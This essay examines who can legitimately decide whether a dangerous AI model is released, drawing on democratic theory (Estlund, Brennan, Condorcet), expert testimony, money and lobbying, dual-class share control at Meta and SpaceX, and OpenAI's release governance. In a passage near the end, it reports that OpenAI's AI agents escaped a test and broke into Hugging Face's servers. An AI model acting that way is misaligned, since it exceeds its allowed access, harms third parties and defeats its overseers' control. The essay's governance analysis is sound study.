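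Estlund therefore requires that a justification for political power be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. A view can be false and still qualify, but not if it is, for example, crazy or vicious, like the belief that one race should rule the others. So an atheist can object to laws that rest on Catholic doctrine, even if the doctrine is true. In *Knowing and Ruling* (2006), part of the same exchange, he doubts that any way of naming the people who know best would pass this test.

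One reason not to give experts the final say is that they may share another trait that distorts their moral judgement. Researchers now know to check for the effects of race, class, sex and religion, but Estlund thinks it reasonable to suspect that there are others. A citizen who learned how many of the experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament had attended effective altruist meetups could reasonably wonder whether their involvement in that movement had such an effect. The experts might still be right, but Estlund argues that the citizen's doubt is enough to undermine their claim to rule her.

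Caplan objected that majorities boss people around too. Estlund agreed in *On Bosses* (2006), but said that some bosses are legitimate and that "because I know best" does not make a boss legitimate. Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that knowing best is at least a better reason than "because there are more of us", and that Estlund's requirement comes close to assuming democracy in order to defend it.

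Estlund does not think numbers or fairness are enough either. Tossing a coin would be as fair as an election and much cheaper, but nobody would feel bound by laws made that way. He compares democracy to a jury trial. A jailer should not free a convict just because he thinks the jury was wrong, since trials tend to reach the right verdict and reasonable people can see that they do. Estlund argues that democracy needs only the same modest reliability.

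Viehoff thinks it unclear whether anyone can draw a principled line between qualified and unqualified views, and Lippert-Rasmussen (2012), in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, argues that the requirement does not rule out every form of epistocracy. Despite these objections, the jury model is a useful standard for the director's board. The board would meet it only if people outside the company could see that its procedure spots dangerous models better than chance, which does not seem true of Thursday's vote.

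### Who writes the exam?

In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, Jason Brennan (2011) starts from the harm that ignorant people do when they have power. He imagines a jury that ignores the evidence and convicts the defendant, and argues that nobody should enforce the verdict even if the defendant is guilty. He also imagines a physician who lets a witch doctor choose a prescription by reading the letters in alphabet soup. The physician has wronged his patient even if the soup happens to spell out the right drug. Brennan concludes that people have a right not to have momentous decisions forced on them by decision-makers who are incompetent or who decide incompetently. He thinks elections with universal suffrage violate this right.

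In a comment on Econlib (2011), Brennan distinguishes the claim that expertise is a reason to give someone power from the claim that incompetence is a reason not to make others accept someone's power. He avoids the expert/boss fallacy by relying only on the claim about incompetence. He admits that restricting the vote seems to fail Estlund's requirement, but considers it a smaller injustice than universal suffrage. A Cato Institute review of his book *Against Democracy* describes two ways to limit the power of less knowledgeable voters. Voters could take an exam, such as the civics part of the US citizenship test, or a council of knowledgeable people could veto democratic decisions.

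Brennan's principle is about decisions that governments impose by force. A company does not threaten anyone by releasing a model, but it may expose people to a danger they cannot refuse, so it seems natural to extend the principle to this case. The principle would then count against the director's vote, whichever way she cast it. But it would count equally against handing the decision to the wrong researcher, and it provides no way to identify which researcher that is, so someone has to devise a test.

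People who control a test can use it to keep power. Officials in the American South used literacy tests to stop Black citizens from voting, and could give hard questions to some applicants and easy ones to others. Brennan replies that a law against atheists driving would be unjust, but would not make all driving tests unjust. He is right, but if a driving test passed bad drivers, people would see the crashes, and a test of political or scientific judgement has no such visible check.

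Viehoff describes how a test of expertise can become unreliable even if the people who designed it were honest. Once people obey whoever has a certain qualification, it becomes worth having even without the expertise, so non-experts set out to get it. Those who already hold it have little reason to replace it with a better one, and everyone else may not notice that it no longer identifies experts.

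An exam in alignment would be hard to grade. If it asked whether 3,000 trials without a failure are strong evidence that a model is safe, each of the director's researchers would mark the other's answer wrong. They could probably agree on easier questions, such as what the trials measured. An exam limited to those questions could exclude a director who had not read the briefing papers, but it could not help anyone choose between the people who wrote them.

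### What can a majority of novices know?

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved a theorem that seems to support letting everyone vote. Suppose 101 people answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a probability *p* of being right. The probability that a majority is right is the sum of the chances that exactly 51, 52 and so on up to 101 of them are:

P = Σ C(101, k) pᵏ(1 − p)¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, for k from 51 to 101

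Here C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of 101. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time, but this falls to about 2% if each voter is right 40% of the time.

| Chance that each voter is right | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 | Majority of 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 98% | Practically 100% |
| 51% | 53% | 58% | 74% |
| 49% | 47% | 42% | 26% |
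| 40% | 25% | 2% | Practically zero |

Adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right if each voter is right more often than chance, and less likely if each is right less often. Estlund sees no reason to assume that voters do better than chance. People have systems of belief, and if the system is wrong, they can be wrong nearly every time. This could easily happen to novices on a technical question. A model that passes its trials looks safe to most people. If it is dangerous, most of them will be mistaken, and asking a thousand more will make the majority more likely to be wrong.

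Novices who guess can also outvote an expert. If 100 people vote by coin toss and one expert is right 90% of the time, the majority of the 101 is right about 53% of the time, because the expert's vote matters only when the others split evenly. If the group knew who the expert was, it would do far better to let her decide.

The theorem also assumes that voters judge independently, and directors who have read the same briefing papers are no more independent than experts who copy one another. Estlund adds that someone usually reduces a political choice to two options before anyone votes, and may have discarded the best option. The director, for example, has to choose between releasing the model now and waiting six months, but nobody asked her about releasing it to a few customers first.

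### Facts for experts, values for citizens?

A common compromise is to let experts settle the facts and citizens settle the values. Viehoff gives a case where this works. A passenger on a plane has a heart attack, and a doctor who cannot perform the resuscitation himself tells another passenger what to do. She should obey him, even though he may be no better than she is at judging whether they have a duty to save the man. Similarly, if citizens had voted to minimise the spread of a disease, the government's chief scientist might have authority over how to do it. In both cases people have already agreed on the aim. But governments mostly have to weigh aims against each other, and Viehoff does not think technical expertise gives anyone authority to do that.

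How much risk to accept seems like a question for citizens. Suppose they decide that releasing a dangerous model would be 99 times as bad as needlessly holding back a safe one. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, release has the lower expected harm when 99*p* is less than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is below 1%. The experts then only have to supply *p*. If an optimistic expert puts it at 0.1% and a pessimistic one at 10%, the citizens' rule leads to release under the first estimate and to holding the model back under the second.

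| How much worse a dangerous release is than a needless delay | Highest acceptable risk | On the optimist's estimate | On the pessimist's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 16.7% | Release | Release |
| 99 times | 1% | Release | Wait |
| 9,999 times | 0.01% | Wait | Wait |

If citizens think a dangerous release is 5 times or 9,999 times as bad as a delay, their values alone determine the decision, whichever researcher is right. If they think it is 99 times as bad, the decision depends entirely on which researcher they believe. The compromise is worth trying because it will sometimes reveal that the experts' disagreement doesn't affect the decision. When the disagreement does affect it, whoever chooses the expert gains the power to decide.

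The factual half of the question is also hard to separate from the half about values. Citizens cannot judge how bad a dangerous release would be until someone tells them what the model might do, which researchers dispute. Researchers' estimates also depend partly on their values. When a test result is ambiguous, a researcher risks a false alarm if she counts it as a failure and risks missing a real danger if she doesn't. Her choice depends partly on which mistake she thinks is worse, so the estimate she gives citizens already reflects some of her values. In a field with frequent, visible outcomes, people could see whether her estimates were too high or too low and correct for it, but in alignment they might never find out.

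Whether a risk is acceptable also depends on who is being asked to accept it. Shareholders might sensibly accept a 1% risk in return for a large profit, but people who would share the danger and not the profit don't have that reason to accept it.

### The expert as adviser

Raz argues for obeying an expert outright instead of weighing her opinion against one's own, because weighing leads to more mistakes. When a person overrules a better judge, she errs at her own higher rate. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski supports this argument with experiments on rats and people. If a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise, rats learn to predict green every time and are right 75% of the time. People predict green about three times in four, so they are right only about 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²).

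Lackey, in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, thinks this proves less than it seems to. A person could match the rats by giving the expert's opinion great weight while still considering her own reasons, and could beat them by following the expert except when she knows the expert is wrong. Zagzebski accepts that a patient should not obey a physician who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour. Lackey replies that the patient can see the prescription is absurd only by comparing it with other things she knows, and Raz and Zagzebski want her to avoid that kind of weighing.

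Lackey proposes that people should always treat experts as advisers. An adviser gives evidence, as an expert witness does to a jury, and should be able to explain it and answer questions. Lackey imagines an oncologist who hasn't seen a patient's test results but tells him he has pancreatic cancer, relying on a competent colleague's word. The diagnosis is right, and she may even know it is, but she is in no position to give it because she could not answer his questions. The same problem arises when an executive passes the safety team's conclusion to the board without knowing how the team reached it.

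Lackey argues, much as Goldman answered Hardwig, that even a complete novice can weigh evidence about an expert's reliability, which brings back the director's original problem. Lackey also says, correctly, that a novice who cannot tell which expert is right can tell which is clearer, more open-minded and a better listener. But an expert can have all these virtues and be wrong.

Still, advisers are easier to judge than authorities, because the director does not have to decide which researcher is right. She can ask both researchers what their disagreement depends on and what evidence would change their minds. If both said that a blind test of the optimist's search method would matter most, she could vote to wait for the test without accepting either one's conclusion.

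Citizens' assemblies work in much the same way. Organisers choose the members by lot, experts brief them and answer questions, and the members discuss the issue and make recommendations. In 2016 and 2017, an Irish assembly of 99 citizens and a chair spent five weekends on abortion and recommended a more liberal law. The government then held a referendum in May 2018, and about two thirds of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. The assembly had no power to change the law, so nobody had to show that its members or experts deserved to rule.

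The dispute over abortion, however, is mainly about values. An assembly could make a good case for how cautious AI companies should be, and might be fairer than a board of directors to the people who bear the risk. But its members would be novices at judging whether the optimist's method would have found a hidden fault, and 99 of them would have no advantage over seven. An opinion poll would not help with that question either. If a poll showed that many reasonable people did not want companies to decide, Estlund would have grounds to doubt the companies' authority, but the result would not show that anyone else judged the danger better.

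An assembly's members also hear only the experts the organisers invite and answer only the question the organisers ask. Whoever appoints and pays the organisers can therefore influence the recommendation without a vote.

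## How do wealthy and influential people gain control of safety decisions?

If the director's company had a billionaire majority shareholder who wanted to know whether the model is dangerous, he could afford any adviser or test on the market. But he would be as much a novice as the director, so he would have the same trouble telling which to trust. His money would help him much more if he only wanted the model released. Without knowing anything about alignment, he could choose who briefs the board, replace the directors, fund researchers whose views he likes, and help elect the politicians who write the rules.

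### Can money buy knowledge?

In 1973 the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni coined the term "credence goods" for services that buyers cannot judge even after receiving them. Levy's driver bought a credence good, since he never finds out whether the old brake pads needed replacing. A safety assessment is also a credence good, because the board may never learn whether it was any good.

George Akerlof showed in 1970, using the example of used cars, that good products can disappear from a market when sellers know their quality and buyers don't. The same reasoning applies to safety assessments. Suppose a careful assessment costs $800,000 to produce and is worth $1 million to a board, while a superficial one costs $200,000 and is worth $400,000. A board that thinks half of all assessments are careful, but can't tell which, will pay at most the average value of $700,000. That doesn't cover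 the careful assessors' costs, so they leave the market. Boards then realise that only superficial assessments remain and pay no more than $400,000, although they would have paid more than $800,000 for an assessment they knew was careful.

Used cars still sell, partly because dealers offer guarantees and have reputations to protect. Both remedies rely on the buyer eventually noticing a bad car. A guarantee on a safety assessment would pay out only after a visible failure, which might never come or might be a catastrophe. In Akerlof's model, sellers also know the quality of what they are selling, whereas some bad alignment researchers sincerely believe they are good. Some good researchers would stay in the market even at a loss because they care about the outcome, but that doesn't help the billionaire find them.

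Wentworth, who doubted that people could outsource alignment research, makes a broader argument in *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth*. There is probably some way for Jeff Bezos to cure cancer in five years with a billion dollars, and somebody may even know what it is, but Bezos can't distinguish that person from the thousands who wrongly think they know. Wentworth compares money to the nitrogen used to make ammonia, which is no help once the hydrogen runs out. Louis XV's money could not buy him a smallpox vaccine, and he died of the disease in 1774, the same year that a dairy farmer protected his own family with cowpox.

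Wentworth claims that knowledge can be what a rich person lacks, which is plainly true. Wentworth also makes the stronger claim that knowledge is usually the only thing lacking once a person's income reaches the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. That threshold seems much too low for alignment, where the computing alone for an experiment on a large model can cost more.

Yudkowsky applies a similar argument to hiring in his essay for MIRI. He thinks a donor who paid recognised geniuses from other fields $5 million each would get little good alignment research. These people proved themselves in fields where results quickly show who is right, and they might do worse without that feedback. They may also have chosen those fields because success there is easy to see. He writes that neither they nor the donor could tell good work from bad without his supervision. He concedes that very talented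 people in their twenties who are interested and have done the reading have better odds than a random person. He has slightly more hope for a credible promise to pay large sums afterwards to whoever turns out to have done good work.

Paying for work after it is done helps only if someone can recognise by then whether it is good. A donor who wants Yudkowsky as a judge also needs a reason to prefer him to Christiano, who disagrees with him about much of this. The argument is also too strong for the parts of alignment that other laboratories can check, because there a donor could pay a physicist with no background in the field and still find out whether her method worked.

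Having more money to give does little to improve a billionaire's choice of research teams. Suppose a hundred teams apply to him for funding and two of them are good. His screening passes 80% of good teams and 20% of bad ones, which is much better than guessing. On average, 1.6 good teams and 19.6 bad ones pass, so only about 7.5% of the teams that pass are good. That share is the same whether he can afford to fund five of them or all 21.

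| Screening | Good teams that pass | Bad teams that pass | Share that is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 98 | 2% |
| One screening | 1.6 | 19.6 | 7.5% |
| One screening, ten times as many applicants of each kind | 16 | 196 | 7.5% |
| One screening, after the money attracts 100 more bad teams | 1.6 | 39.6 | 3.9% |
| Two screenings that rely on the same evidence | 1.6 | 19.6 | 7.5% |
| Two independent screenings | 1.3 | 3.9 | 25% |

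The billionaire can raise the share of good teams with a second, independent screening, but a second committee that also looks at doctorates and publication lists would not help. If he funds every team that passes, his money is not wasted, because there is a 96% chance that at least one of them is good, and one success may be enough if people can recognise it later. He is much worse off if he wants advice quickly, because more than nine in ten of the teams he might ask are bad.

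Another reader of Wentworth's essay took seriously the idea of gathering power and resources now and waiting until events make clear how to use them. That is easier than buying knowledge, because a novice can tell whether he has received the shares, lobbyists or television advertisements he paid for.

### Choosing which experts the board hears

The cheapest way to influence a decision is to choose the advisers. If an AI model is dangerous, each of ten independent experts might have a 30% chance of wrongly calling it safe. The chance that at least one of them does would then be 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. A billionaire could interview all ten and send the board one who calls the model safe. She would be honest and well qualified, and nobody would have told her what to say. If the board didn't know about the other nine interviews, it would take her opinion as ordinary evidence, even though the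 way she was chosen makes it almost uninformative.

Something similar may happen in politics. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 interviews from January and February 2024 with AI policy experts, most of them American, about how the industry influences the US government. In 15 of the interviews, experts mentioned agenda-setting, which means steering policymakers towards some problems and solutions and away from others. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to fight over technical details, and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. The staffer also said that companies can support people whose sincere beliefs already suit them, so they don't need to pay anyone to change their mind.

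Companies also compete over who counts as an expert. In seven interviews, experts worried about the influence of technical or social status. One described company executives who dismiss outside experts as old and out of date and present "the builders" as the people who really understand AI and therefore don't fear it.

The public often cannot see who has a stake in advice on AI policy. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) examines an article that urged governments to base AI policy on science and evidence. The article did not disclose that five of its 17 authors had ties to companies. The five included Meta's vice president of AI research and co-founders of several AI businesses. This failure to disclose doesn't show that the five changed the article's conclusions, and the other twelve authors also signed it.

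Journalists also choose whom to present as an expert. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of the *New York Times* in which 67% of quotations came from representatives of technology companies and 6% came from representatives of civil society. Reporters tended to describe the first group as experts and the second as sceptics.

However, leaving company experts out would be a mistake, because they work with models that nobody else has seen. Wei and colleagues consider some industry participation desirable for that reason. The board would do better to hear the company's expert and also ask how many other experts the company consulted and what they said.

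### Owning the votes

A shareholder with enough votes can simply replace a board that disagrees with him. He may not need to own much of the company, because some companies issue a special class of shares with ten votes each. If a founder owns a fraction *f* of all the shares, his all carry ten votes and everyone else's carry one, then his share of the votes is:

10*f* / (10*f* + 1 − *f*)

This is more than half when *f* exceeds 1/11, so a founder with 9.1% of the shares can outvote all the other owners combined.

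Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta, which develops frontier models. Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists about 2.2 billion ordinary shares and 342 million shares with ten votes each. The ten-vote shares are 13.5% of the total but carry 61% of the votes. Zuckerberg owns nearly all of them, according to a shareholder proposal in PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. If he opposed a measure that every other shareholder supported, it would fail with about 39% of the vote. The proposal therefore called for Meta to publish the results for each class separately, to show how other shareholders voted.

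In 2026, another proposal asked Meta to move to one vote per share over about seven years. According to Boardroom Alpha, Meta's management replied that the existing structure lets the company focus on the long term, and that a lead independent director and independent committees already provide oversight. Barchart (2026) reports that shareholders rejected proposals from outside investors at that year's annual meeting. Those proposals were bound to fail if Zuckerberg voted against them.

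Elon Musk has even firmer control of SpaceX, which acquired xAI, his frontier AI developer, in February 2026 and then prepared to sell shares to the public. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) puts his share of the votes before the sale at 85.1%, and JBizNews' *Going Public, Staying in Command* (2026) reports that he would keep more than 82% afterwards. Under SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), owners of the shares that carry ten votes each also elect a majority of the board by themselves. The Council of Institutional Investors, an association of pension funds and other large investors, objected in a June letter to the company that this right lasts as long as a single ten-vote share exists (CII, 2026). Only the ten-vote shares, which Musk controls, can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director, according to Fortune (2026), so nobody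 can dismiss him without his vote.

Public filings document these powers but do not show that either man has ever overruled a safety team. Shareholders do not vote on individual models, but the executives who decide about releases know that they answer to a board the founder controls. Some other AI companies give part of this power to a trust or a nonprofit foundation.

An owner has a reason to be careful, because a disaster could destroy his fortune. That reason is weaker when his share of the votes exceeds his share of the stock. If Meta's shares lost all their value, Zuckerberg would bear about 13% of the loss, though he had 61% of the votes. The bigger problem is that no shareholder can lose more than his shares are worth. For example, a company worth $1 trillion might be able to earn another $20 billion from a release with a 1% chance of doing $5 trillion of damage to other people. The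 expected damage to them is $50 billion. But even if courts made the company pay until it had nothing left, the shareholders' expected loss would be only 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion, which is less than the $20 billion they could gain.

The best argument for a controlling owner is speed. If Musk became convinced that an xAI model was dangerous, he could order the company to switch it off immediately, while the director's board would still be split three against three. He could do so even if it cost the other shareholders billions, whereas a chief executive who feared dismissal might hesitate. He could also order the model back on just as quickly, against everyone's advice. Whether this speed protects the public depends on how well he judges the danger, and owning the votes is no evidence of good judgment.

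### Paying for the research

Private donors supported alignment research long before governments did. MIRI relied on donations for years when hardly any university worked on the subject. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Its grants for reducing long-term risks, including those from AI, rose from about $2 million in 2015 to more than $100 million in 2021. The British government founded its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, only in 2023. Without these donors, the director might have had no pessimistic researcher to consult.

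The same history shows how much a few people could decide. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire, set up a fund in 2022 that planned to give at least $100 million a year to similar causes. The fund closed because his exchange collapsed that November, although nobody had shown that the fund chose its projects badly. Researchers who had planned around its grants had to find other money.

It is harder to say whether donors have influenced what researchers believe. A donor who fears AI will tend to fund people who fear it too, and they will train others. After ten years the field may largely agree with the donor, even though everyone in it is sincere. This would be a case of Nguyen's runaway echo chamber, sustained by the donor's money. But researchers might also agree because they looked at the evidence and found it alarming. As with the cancer studies that Goldman cites, the source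 of the money is a reason for caution but does not prove distortion.

Yudkowsky suspects that funding distorts the field in a different way. He says most safety researchers choose problems on which they can appear to succeed, publish a paper and get funded, and avoid harder ones on which they would probably fail. In his view, another billion dollars would mostly produce noise that drowned out the little real progress. The table row with 100 extra bad teams shows how this could happen. But it assumes that money attracts pretenders faster than it attracts talented researchers, which Yudkowsky asserts without measuring.

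Companies can influence academic research through their money and computing resources. In ten of the interviews by Wei and colleagues, experts named academia as a channel of influence. University researchers often need a company's computing resources to study large models, and may drift towards questions that are useful to the company. Birhane and colleagues add that large technology companies sponsor leading conferences on the harms of algorithms. They published this criticism at one of those conferences, so sponsorship does not silence all critics.

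### Elections and lobbying

Unless a law requires otherwise, AI companies make their own safety decisions. Supporters and opponents of this arrangement both spent heavily before the US midterm elections of November 2026.

Leading the Future, a political funding network that favours light federal regulation, had raised $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First Action, which wants more government oversight, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Both totals come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), Leading the Future spent at least $54 million on the elections and Public First more than $63 million. Elon Musk alone spent more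 than $445 million on the election in general, not only on AI.

Leading the Future backed 48 candidates, of whom 41 (85%) won, while Public First backed 17, of whom 10 (59%) won. These win rates are weak evidence of what the money achieved, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would probably have won anyway. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes an analysis by The Intercept, which found that only 5% of direct spending by the two largest AI networks went to contested general-election races.

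Individual contests are more informative, and they do not show that money reliably wins. Alex Bores, who had designed New York's AI law, lost his primary even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. In South Carolina, Leading the Future spent more than $4.1 million supporting a Republican senator who lost, although Donald Trump had carried the state by 18 points. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Musk spent about $224 million on Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races.

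Winning candidates do not always do what their donors hoped. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida, but he endorsed state AI rules that its funders opposed. Employees can also restrain a donor. Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after many people at OpenAI objected to the campaign against Bores.

The money may have had effects that election results don't reveal. A legislator who saw $8 million go into one New York primary might decide not to write a bill on AI, and nobody would record that decision. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, instead expects members of Congress to fear voters more than AI donors. On election day, two thirds of voters told pollsters that AI would do more harm than good. Both effects are plausible, and the spending figures don't show which is stronger. The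 figures are also incomplete, because Leading the Future has a nonprofit arm that can run issue advertisements without naming its donors.

Donors who oppose a new law have an advantage over donors who want one. A federal bill has to pass the House, usually needs 60 of 100 votes in the Senate, and then needs the president's signature or a veto override. Its supporters have to win at every stage, while 41 senators can usually stop it. Donors with too little access to get a law passed may therefore still have enough to block or dilute one.

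Lobbyists provide that access between elections. Wei and colleagues cite figures showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington more than doubled between 2022 and 2023, and that industry hired 85% of those working on it in 2023. Senior members of the European Commission held 77% of their registered meetings about AI that year with industry. These counts predate most of the current laws and don't show what anyone agreed to in the meetings.

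Money spent in support of stricter rules deserves the same scrutiny. Wei and colleagues' interviewees disagreed about why a company might ask for regulation. One thought that some companies put public safety first. The former congressional staffer thought that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, which costs them nothing and forces competitors to catch up. Voters can't tell from the size of Anthropic's donation which explanation is right, or whether both are.

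### Moving into government

Some people with a stake in AI companies enter government. Birhane and colleagues studied news articles and found ten prominent cases of people moving between government and industry: six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of the ten, officials still owned part of a company in the industry while in office.

Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, became an adviser to and shareholder in Mistral, a French AI company. Wei and colleagues report that he then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted Mistral from some requirements. They also describe how a senior aide to Chuck Schumer, then the leader of the US Senate, joined Microsoft. Schumer later organised a forum on AI, and Microsoft was the only company with two representatives at the first meeting. The lobbying for Mistral is direct evidence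 of an attempt to change the law, but Microsoft's second invitation may have had nothing to do with the aide.

Companies can also pay for government staff. Some of Wei and colleagues' interviewees described technical posts that industry funded because the government had no budget for them. Such staff may prevent badly written rules, and the former congressional staffer thought they sometimes make the most extreme rules less likely. A company may see no difference between these two effects. But a government that excluded everyone with industry ties would have few people who had trained a frontier model.

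### Has industry captured AI policy?

Capture occurs when a body meant to oversee an industry serves that industry's interests instead. Economists have studied it since at least George Stigler's work in 1971, and it does not require bribery. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that industry groups have more resources than the public and care more about the outcome. Suppose a rule would cost five companies $200 million each and benefit 300 million people by $10 each. The public would gain three times as much as the companies lost, but each company would have good reason to spend millions fighting the rule, and hardly anyone would spend an afternoon defending it to gain $10. The paper also argues that AI is especially prone to capture because it changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and regulators know less than the companies they regulate.

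Stigler's best-known examples were companies that wanted strict rules to keep out competitors. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed mostly feared instead that influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against rivals. Most did not think industry had captured US AI policy, although many worried about its influence. Wei and colleagues conducted the interviews before the 2026 campaign and did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI.

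Birhane and colleagues are more alarmed, and think the public should treat the situation as an emergency. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 recent news articles. But the list includes exaggerating what a technology can do and complaining in public about unfair rules, which companies may do without influencing anyone. Two people labelled each article, and at first they agreed completely on only 21 and had no label in common on 35, though they later settled their differences by discussion. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that the study can't show whether any of these mechanisms changed a regulation.

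The choice of articles also strongly affected how often lobbying appeared. It came up in 40% of the 25 articles chosen because they dealt with regulation and industry influence, but in only 3% of the 75 Reuters reports. Lobbyists mostly work in private, so ordinary news coverage probably misses much of what they do, while a hand-picked set overstates how often lobbying appears in the news.

The two studies also define "capture" differently. Wei and colleagues count something as capture only if industry influence produces a policy that harms the public interest. That is a better definition, but a novice can't easily apply it to AI safety. If a new law let the director's company release its model, the optimist would call it sensible policy and the pessimist would call it capture. To decide who was right, someone would have to know how dangerous the model was. An outsider can at least find out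 who paid for a study, who met the minister and who owned shares at the time, if the law requires people to disclose it.

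## Who can stop a model inside an AI company?

In the director's company, seven people vote on whether to release the model. At the largest AI companies, the chief executive or a few senior managers usually decide, and the board may be able to step in. The table shows who makes the decision at five of these companies and who can overrule it. The OpenAI row is based on the company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and on promises it made to two state attorneys general. The other rows are based on safety policies the companies published in 2025, which may have changed since.

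| Company | Who approves a release | Who else can block it | Who appoints and removes these people | Technical knowledge required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses | The Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board | The company's board appoints the chief executive, and the nonprofit appoints and removes that board | None stated |
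| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together | The board, by overruling or replacing the chief executive | The board appoints the chief executive, and a trust elects some of the directors | None stated |
| Google DeepMind | Internal councils approve the plan for a model that nears a danger threshold | Nobody outside management named | Google's management | None stated |
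| Meta | Senior managers | Nobody named | Management, under a board that Mark Zuckerberg's votes control | None stated |
| xAI | Nobody named, though each major risk has an "owner" | Nobody named | The management of SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls | None stated |

Some of these people know a great deal about AI. The chair of OpenAI's committee is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and Anthropic's officer is also its chief science officer. But the companies could replace either of them with a novice without breaking these rules.

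### How OpenAI approves a model

OpenAI's framework covers severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It tracks three abilities that could lead to such harm: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research.

Before a release, employees test the model and write a report on what it can do. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, reads the report and judges whether the model has reached a "High" or "Critical" level of any of the three abilities. The group can ask for deeper testing. If the model has reached one of these levels, employees write a second report on the safeguards they plan and the risk that would remain. The group then recommends releasing the model, gathering more evidence or strengthening the safeguards.

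The group cannot stop a release. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision and may make it without the group. OpenAI says this means the group cannot "filibuster", or hold up a decision by withholding its advice. Whoever makes the final decision also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks its chair, so a member who objected too often might not get a second term.

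Outsiders cannot easily judge how expert the group is. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported in April 2025 that an OpenAI spokesperson named the chair, Sandhini Agarwal, but that the framework did not identify the members. The Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, had also lost two heads in less than a year. OpenAI moved the first, Aleksander Mądry, to other research, and his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down to work on healthcare applications of AI. The *Financial Times* later reported that the company had disbanded the team in July 2026. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

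OpenAI's managers stopped some work in the summer of 2026. In July, the company disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also found that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first.

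Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified good enough safeguards. But OpenAI decides what is good enough, and it was rewriting the framework while it assessed Astra, which it later released. The pause shows that the company's managers will stop work when they are worried themselves, but it is weaker evidence about what they would do if only their advisers were worried.

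### The committee that can overrule the chief executive

Unlike the advisory group, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop a model. When OpenAI created the committee in May 2024, its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, and several employees. By September, Altman had left the committee and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor, had become its chair.

The committee gained firmer backing in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, still controls it. The attorneys general of Delaware and California investigated the change and obtained promises from OpenAI before allowing it. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), the committee can stop the release of a new product, and the nonprofit can appoint and remove the company's directors.

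OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) also requires the company's directors to consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, on safety and security issues. If the shipping financier sat on this board, she could not vote to release a model just because a delay would cost money. She could still argue that beating a less careful competitor serves the mission, which is to ensure that very capable AI benefits all of humanity.

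The committee may not be very independent of the people it oversees. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, points out in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* that the nonprofit and the company had identical boards except for Kolter, who sat only on the nonprofit's. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a promise to separate the boards slightly more, so that within a year at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, would have no seat on the company's board. The other directors could still serve on both boards and would be supervising themselves.

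Critics of the restructuring disagreed about how much the committee's power matters. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome a substantial improvement on the original plan, partly because the nonprofit could halt a release. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. His argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because managers who expect a veto may fix a model before the committee sees it. Outsiders would then see no vetoes even though the committee was working well.

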